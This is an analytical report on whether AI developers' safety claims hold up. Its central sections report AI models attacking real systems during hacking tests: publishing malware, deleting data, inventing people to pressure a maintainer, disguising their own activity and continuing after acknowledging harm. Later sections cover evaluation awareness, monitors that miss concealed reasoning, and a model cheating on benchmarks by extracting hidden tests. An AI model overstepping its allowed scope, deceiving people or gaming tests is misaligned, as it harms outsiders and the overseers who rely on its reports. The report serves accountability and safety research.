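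A company that grades one answer at a time can miss a dangerous plan spread across several answers that each look acceptable. Brinsa reports that OpenAI, in its response to GAO, reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, 99% of the responses were acceptable, but ChatGPT still failed the only test GAO gave it. In a GAO video interview quoted by FedScoop, the agency's Kevin Walsh said that one company had similarly pointed out how many of more than 300 prompts had ended in refusals, redirections or harmless answers, but that "we got the nefarious information that we were after."

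GAO's tests can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO ran only one test per platform, divided the tests between two scenarios, and did not publish which platform was which. The tests also don't give a failure rate. According to Brinsa, GAO's rule was to continue until it got potentially feasible information or had spent 24 working hours without getting any. That is a sensible way to find out whether something is possible, but it can't show how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

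GAO also did not show that the attacks would have worked. According to Brinsa, it called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, and safety and time constraints kept it from verifying every step. Some plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions misplaced roads in one case and, in another, walls that would have made the targets hard to see. A competent attacker might correct such errors, but those who most need a chatbot's help would presumably struggle to.

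The tests also don't show how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and argues that the danger comes from assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but GAO did not measure the time saved, because none of the four tests had a person attempt the same job without AI.

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, which GAO's results can neither support nor contradict. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models and said it could not verify the findings. Casar made a similar complaint that evidence about Anthropic's own safeguards was unavailable, but in this case GAO was withholding the evidence. GAO had a good reason not to publish its prompts, but it could have shown a company the relevant transcripts privately. OpenAI evidently found and reviewed its own transcripts.

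### A card less reassuring than its headline

Analysts can sometimes challenge a safety claim without running any tests. In 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes the results. Outsiders could not test the models at the time because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive.

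CAISS found three safety measures in the card's own data on which the new model did worse than older ones. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. The model also handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but CAISS argues that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest sign that the model was presented as better than the evidence shows.

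CAISS's complaint is that the *evidence does not support* the headline. This seems fair if the headline led people to expect no serious regressions. But a model can be safer overall and still be worse in a few areas, so the regressions alone don't prove the overall judgement wrong. How much they matter also depends on the underlying rates, which a ratio such as "seven times" does not give.

Readers can check OpenAI's October addendum the same way. The company announced safety improvements, and most scores rose. But the score for refusing extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and the hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%. The first change is small enough to be noise, and neither contradicts the claim about mental health, but they don't support the broader conclusion that the update made the model better at everything.

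CAISS had other objections that a new test might not have uncovered. Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about *contamination*, the presence of test questions in the training data. It had also added a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outsider who got a lower score than Anthropic's could have trouble telling whether the model was weaker than advertised or the safeguard had lowered its score. CAISS also concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

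CAISS also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination and comparisons with competitors than OpenAI or Google did. Because CAISS relied on Anthropic's card, it could show that the presentation did not match the numbers, but it could not check the numbers themselves, and it could criticize the regressions only because Anthropic had published them.

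### Grok 4's missing results and Anthropic's missed gap

xAI gave critics much less to work with. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed or would follow. A year earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the company had made a voluntary commitment to be transparent about its models' risk assessments and their outcomes.

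Hendrycks may have been right that xAI ran the tests, but his statement would be true whether Grok 4 had passed or failed them, so it gave the public no reason to think the model was safe. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but his questions were reasonable, and nobody outside xAI could answer them at launch.

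Grok 4's visible faults were much easier to check. Users noticed that it searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI confirmed this, explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Ordinary use exposes this sort of behavior within days, but it is much less likely to reveal whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

In August 2026, Anthropic corrected a gap in one of its safeguards and disclosed that it had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap was in a classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. An outsider would have struggled to discover it because a classifier is only one of several layers of protection. If the model itself refuses a harmful request, the user sees a refusal whether or not the classifier is working. Multiple layers make a product safer, but they also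 make a broken layer easier to overlook unless the company tests each one separately.

The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favor, but it also shows that the company's own checks missed the gap for most of a year. It made Anthropic look worse, at least briefly, than a developer that says only that it has run its tests. xAI had published no results for Grok 4 at launch that could later need correcting.

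## Were developers' explanations of model misconduct borne out?

When a model does harm that nobody asked for, its developer is usually the first to explain why. Outsiders find the explanation harder to check than a refusal rate because the developer holds the transcripts. Anthropic explained one such case in the summer of 2026 and withdrew much of its explanation within two months, after running its own experiments.

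On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the real computer systems of three organizations during tests of hacking skill. It had searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In each of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

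Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and it entered a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified its environment as real.

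According to Forkast, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure would be a fault in the model's own aims or judgement. Anthropic argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation.

### The fourth incident

In a passage of the July post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic also reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs. The review covered only runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling material for METR's upcoming independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found transcripts of other runs that had also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems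 after failing to abort its task.

The search apparently failed because it left out the relevant transcripts, so reading the 141,006 it did include more carefully would not have helped. The fourth incident also moved the start of the problem back from April to January, which means nobody had noticed it for at least six months.

Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10 to ask whether it believed it had found every unauthorized action and, if not, what prevented a complete accounting. On September 2, Casar complained that the company had still not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones.

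Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", a phrase that does not rule out milder cases. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but finding four known incidents again is a weak test of the method. A method that catches only 70% of such incidents would catch all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

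The count of three was *true only in a narrower setting*. It was accurate for the runs Anthropic had reviewed, but most readers would have taken it as the total. Anthropic corrected the count itself, but it might not have found the missing transcripts if it hadn't had to give material to an outside analyst.

### What the model said it believed

Anthropic's explanation in July relied on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could reach was simulated. In the August 10 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), 22 members of Congress asked why this evidence was enough. They noted that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behavior, and asked whether the company had tested the stated belief in any other way.

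Anthropic replied on August 24. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as "evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Anthropic's reply also gave reason to doubt that explanation. In a passage that Casar quotes, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had correctly recognized that its next action would be a real attack if the environment was real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later agreed that the matter could have been handled better.

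In September, Anthropic published an assessment that withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now named two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, or reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, or continuing to try to solve the task even when this could do harm.

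The evidence for biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 judged the same material differently when asked about it outside the incident. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. Anthropic then gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. They answered "real" for 79% of the pieces. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a direct question forces an answer. But the actions in which the model ignored the question don't explain the gap, because it took a view in most of the others and that view was nearly always wrong.

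A second experiment addresses the July explanation more directly. If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model noted that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays both with and without them.

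Mythos 5's beliefs did affect its behavior, however. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed near-certainty that it was causing harm before it would stop. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

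The July explanation fitted the other two models even less consistently. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that it was allowed to attack. The internal research model stopped when it realized its mistake, but it continued the attack in most replays, so the good outcome may have been luck.

These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, and other Claude models graded many of the replays. They still deserve more trust than the July statement because they are unfavorable to Anthropic and come from several methods. The company also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can repeat part of the work.

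The *evidence did not support* the July explanation when Anthropic gave it, and the September experiments suggest that it was also largely wrong, at least for Mythos 5. The letter to Congress is harder to judge because of the words "misaligned goals". Anthropic still maintains that it found no sign of the models pursuing any goal beyond the exercise, so the sentence can be defended literally. But a member of Congress would presumably have taken it to mean that the models were not at fault, which was wrong. The claim is therefore *true only in a narrower setting*. Casar's reply shows that Anthropic had already run replay experiments by August 24 and gave very little information about their results. That is a reason to ask what the writers of the letter knew, but it does not show that they meant to mislead.

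The September assessment partly supports the letter's assurance about commercial safeguards, which Casar had challenged. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 on general sale, would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the safeguard for autonomous work in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation for defensive security work, does not have Fable 5's classifiers. Unless those customers have some other protection, the assurance does not cover Mythos 5, which behaved worst.

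Anthropic also tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and flags sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake, much the same mistake Anthropic's staff had made in July.

### A test with the internet open on purpose

The misconfiguration was still a cause, because Claude could not have reached anyone if Irregular's environment had been sealed. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. But a more careful model in the same environment would have noticed that it was on the real internet and stopped. Both faults were necessary for the harm, so neither excuses the other, and the letter was wrong to present them as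 alternatives by writing "rather than".

A separate case helps to divide the blame because it involved the same model without the accidental internet access. Between July 25 and 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%), 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with other models. The Sol run accounted for two of the 19 actions.

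In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who reviews changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions stemmed from a single line of activity. The 21% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start, even apart from the uncertainty of a small sample.

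AISI accepted several faults of its own:

- It had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable.
- It had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran.
- It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

The last of these could explain much of the behavior, since an agent with no legitimate way to succeed has more reason to look for an illegitimate one. But AISI also saw the behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic acknowledged in August that failures in both security controls and model behavior had contributed.

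The UK case also makes Anthropic's September assessment, which did not cover that case, less reassuring. Anthropic wrote that in its own four incidents, Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. But in the UK case, AISI saw agents leave and pick up material for one another, and Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public. Anthropic's statements may be accurate for the four incidents, but they don't establish how Mythos 5 behaves in general.

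### Attacking after admitting the harm

AISI then investigated whether the model had made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. During long tasks, the model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers edited the summary, first replacing misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then adding up to 16 statements indicating, implicitly or explicitly, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, for a total of 225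 per model.

Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is alarming, but the prohibition worked in the other 22, after 16 factual statements had changed nothing. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays, strong hints had little effect on what the model did, while a blunt statement had a large effect. A tester could reduce the risk considerably by stating the limits of an exercise plainly, though a model that needs to be told not to attack strangers still has a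 fault.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the rates do not refer only to completed actions.

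One copy of the model answered the question and another did the work, and the second may never have considered it. The answers therefore don't show that the models knew the truth and attacked anyway. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but acknowledge that they would need details of the training to find out.

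The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the 2026 date, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, and the researchers take this one-sidedness as a sign of "motivated reasoning". It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments will mostly support the wrong answer, whatever produces them. A fairer test would include a simulated target and check whether the errors still favored carrying on. The researchers' more persuasive observation is that Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack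 of ability does not explain them.

Anthropic looks better if the test environment was at fault rather than the model, while AISI has the opposite incentive because its own exercise had targeted members of the public. They also shared findings as they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Still, each published evidence against the explanation that favoured it, and they agree on the main point, that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards finishing the task.

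### Why did newer models behave better?

Anthropic and AISI agree less about what has happened since. Both built simulated exercises to see whether other models would do the same. Anthropic recreated elements of its incidents, including an exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and measured how often a model took a severely harmful action. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, ran each several times, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

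| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 30% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | 0.3% |

Both tests show a large improvement, but their estimates of how much of the problem remains differ greatly. Differences in the exercises and the definitions of harm may explain much of the gap. The models' suspicions about their situation could also explain some of it. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may be too high for the real world. In AISI's test, the newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was checking their alignment, so the rates of 1% and 0.3% may be too low.

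Anthropic hypothesizes that changes in training made the difference. It found that adding more training exercises designed to improve alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and that this kind of reasoning had become less common across its released models. Järviniemi and colleagues did not attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often, so the researchers could not tell whether the models were behaving better or just recognizing the test more often. Anthropic and AISI could both be right, because Anthropic was mainly explaining the decline in biased reasoning and AISI the decline in attacks. But Anthropic's evidence does not yet show that Mythos 5.1 would not attack a real maintainer.

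The groups also differ on what caused the fault. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but it had no access to the training data and could not check. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in the training records but no increase as training went on, and took this as a sign that the training did not directly encourage it. One would also expect a steady rate if training neither created the habit nor did much to remove it. Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

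AISI's results for OpenAI's models suggest that the problem extends beyond one company. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the responses it was getting as fabricated. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason given in its reasoning was that the attack would be impractical. This is less reassuring than a refusal on principle, since the same attack may be practical for a more capable successor.

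### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion on August 26. According to Casar's letter to Anthropic, which describes part of the report, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorized communication by the models as early as late May, but the company had not escalated the matter. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at its center and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a brief independent investigation in August.

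Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of its investigation and said it had not released the logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He also said that the company's answers revealed significant security errors by OpenAI and the third-party software it relied on, including poor isolation of the test environment. These are faults in the test environment and oversight, and OpenAI had disclosed some of them itself. They do not contradict its account, so none of the four verdicts applies. His complaint about the logs matters because without them outsiders have limited means of judging how far the models were also to blame.

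A report that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier OpenAI tests could change that judgement considerably. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a letter in which 29 lawmakers cited the report, by Reuters, and asked OpenAI whether its models had evaded the company's safety controls. If OpenAI's staff disconnected the systems, the company ran its tests carelessly, but if a model did, it was acting against the people supervising it. That would be more serious than anything Anthropic found in its own four incidents.

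## Does the evidence support claims that misalignment risk is low?

Anthropic also weakened one of its broadest safety claims after the incidents of summer 2026. In February it had rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as "very low", but in its August risk report it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the incidents. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

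The rating covers only catastrophes, so a model can attack strangers' computers and still count as low risk. Anthropic argues that the risk is low based on its tests, its monitoring and the limits of what its models can do.

### How eight claims become one rating

The August report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It considers what a model with wide access inside an organization might do to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could do this. It could undermine safety research, either by targeted sabotage or by *sandbagging* (deliberately doing worse than it can). It could hide flaws in code, poison the training data of future models, copy itself out of the company's control, or keep running unsupervised inside the company. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

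Anthropic then divides misalignment into what it already knows about and what it may have missed. It estimates the expected harm from each kind by multiplying three factors:

chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do unchecked × chance that nobody stops it

A very small value for any factor keeps the product small. The numbered claims in Anthropic's report mostly fill in these factors:

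| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if unchecked | Would Anthropic stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, in nearly all situations | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and severe, in some situations only | Rated together with harm | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

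Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk that someone has deliberately misaligned a model is low.

Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though Claim 1 does not correspond to any one factor. A covert capability is an ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models. Much of the company's evidence is that it looked for severe misalignment and found none, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it.

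A small chance of being wrong about Claim 1 can therefore outweigh a lot of other evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three checks each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the model hides well enough that each check misses it 80% of the time. The chance that all three miss it then rises to about 2.7%, or 27 times as high, and a fourth check of the same sort would not lower it much.

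Claim 3 has this problem. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- It saw none in earlier models with similar training.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot.
- The training it used was unlikely to produce such a fault.
- Its *alignment assessment*, a set of tests and investigations of how the model behaves, turned up no sign of one.

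Anthropic describes the conclusion from each of these reasons as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the combined conclusion as "very unlikely". Combining the reasons this way is valid if they are independent. But the first and last both assume that Anthropic would have noticed, and Anthropic wrote that it became less confident in the second after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The argument that Anthropic would stop any harm (Claim 5) assumes that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. The argument works poorly for a model that acts only where it expects no monitor, and it does not work for irreversible acts such as a model copying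 itself elsewhere, because much of the monitoring reviews transcripts after the fact. To stop irreversible acts, Anthropic has to rely on barriers such as sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and the security around the model's weights. Sandbagging is even harder to catch, because mediocre work leaves no single event to detect. Anthropic argues separately that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might catch it anyway.

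### Anthropic's case and its own caveats

Anthropic's best argument concerns the misbehavior it has seen. In its view, the models cut corners and overstepped limits because they were trying too hard to finish their tasks, and it found no sign of hidden aims. A catastrophe would require a model to get many difficult steps right without detection, and Anthropic doubts that its current models could. Neither point needs much faith in the tests. The company also raised the rating itself and published four limitations alongside it:

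- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in some situations may be more harmful, and harder to find, than it expects.

The first and third of these could each undo most of the argument. The document also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent check because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

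Other disclosures in the report weaken particular claims. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses in its section headings, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behavior. The unmonitored agents bear on Claim 5, which requires misbehavior to happen where someone is watching. The January hacking incident, which Anthropic failed to notice for at least six months, also bears on this claim. When Anthropic settled on "low", it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's hacking exercise with Mythos 5. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in late October, more than two months later.

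### Three METR reviews in a year

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was practice for obligations the company might later take on. METR responded in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, and in October Jurkovic and colleagues, writing for METR, reviewed Anthropic's August argument.

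| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | Main weak steps | Evidence METR saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Agreed, and found the evidence sufficient overall | Whether bad aims would show in the model's written reasoning; evaluation awareness; how hard sabotage would be | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, written answers, staff interviews |
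| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because of weeks of public use without major incident | Sensitivity of the alignment assessment | Unredacted report, other private materials, METR's own tests |
| October 2026 | Low | Best guess was to agree, mainly because capabilities were limited | Evidence against misalignment; monitoring | Anthropic's internal version of the report |

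The 2025 argument had a simpler foundation, made up of three claims about Opus 4. METR fully agreed with the first, that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of work on its own. It only "mostly" agreed with the other two, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

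METR's main objection was that hiding a bad aim may not be a complex task. A model might learn in training never to write about such an aim. It would then not need to plan its concealment, and a monitor would find nothing in its chain of thought. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, but more plausible if training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

METR asked Anthropic about this, and the company first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR requested details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's follow-up question thus exposed a mistaken assumption that Anthropic had missed while drafting. The issue persisted. In one of his headings for the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

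METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that its model was not learning to hide *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. Anthropic had penalized the hacks it caught, which could teach a model to stop hacking or to hide it better. The company pointed out that hacks in the model's code and mentions of hacking in its reasoning had declined at the same rate, and argued that the mentions should have declined faster if the model were learning concealment. METR did not think anyone could say what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide its hacks.

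METR was also not much impressed by the experiments in which auditors found the faults in deliberately misaligned models. Those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, and some of the auditors had access to the training data, so the experiments provided little evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle fault.

Even so, METR found the 2025 evidence rigorous enough overall to support a low rating. By March 2026 it was less comfortable, because it had noticed some minor misaligned behaviors in Opus 4.6 that the alignment assessment had missed, and thought there might be others. METR (2026) drew on its own time-horizon measurement, preliminary results from several unreleased tests, and Anthropic's materials, but wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use.

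Public use provides evidence about misbehavior that customers would notice. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, because most of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic describes involve its own research and systems. Customers would have no reason to complain, for example, if a model quietly did poor work on Anthropic's safety research.

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They guessed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

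This was the harshest of the three reviews and the one with the least access. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight, and they had none of the interviews and written answers of the year before. Examples they saw only in the private material led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so I'd be cautious about assuming that more evidence would have reassured them.

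Anthropic also changed the basis of its argument between the first review and the last. Its main claims no longer include the models' general unreliability, which METR had accepted most readily. The argument now starts from the claim that the models cannot evade oversight. METR only mostly accepted a similar claim about a much weaker model.

This report's verdict is that the *evidence does not support* Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. METR thinks the overall risk rating of "low" is probably correct, but it relies mostly on one of Anthropic's reasons and gives the others little weight.

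### When a model suspects a test

METR raised evaluation awareness as a significant problem in 2025 and again in March 2026, and Anthropic lists it among its own limitations. Evaluation awareness is the central weakness of these arguments because a model's good behavior in a test it recognizes is weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In AISI's earlier simulations of the malicious-code attack, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2% of runs. The tests may have differed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

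Suppose a model acts harmfully in 30% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see harm in only 1.2% of them. They could look separately at the runs where the model suspected nothing, but there would be only 40 of these in 1,000. If all 40 were harmless, the true rate of harm when the model suspects nothing could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Those 40 runs might also be unusual, for example because the tasks were too short for the model to think about its situation.

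The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in real use than in tests. The model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it may act the same way whatever it suspects. It would help to know how often the model considers this during ordinary work. If the rate there is nearly as high, the suspicion does little to distinguish tests from real use, which makes the test results more informative.

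A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognize tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may be worse at recognizing tests, or it may recognize them without writing that it does. METR warned of the second possibility in its 2025 review, suggesting that a model could learn to identify a test without using its written reasoning at all.

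Anthropic argues that it has stress-tested its alignment assessment against this problem. METR has recommended work that could provide stronger evidence. In 2025 it proposed directly measuring whether a model can tell tests from real use, preferably after training the model to do this well. This would give an upper estimate of the ability that doesn't depend on whether the model's output mentions being tested. In March METR asked for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning.

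### How capable is a model that cheats?

Because the evidence about behavior is in doubt, the argument that risk is low depends mostly on the models' limited capability, and capability has become hard to measure. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and decided not to rely on the result because the model cheated so often. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

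The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

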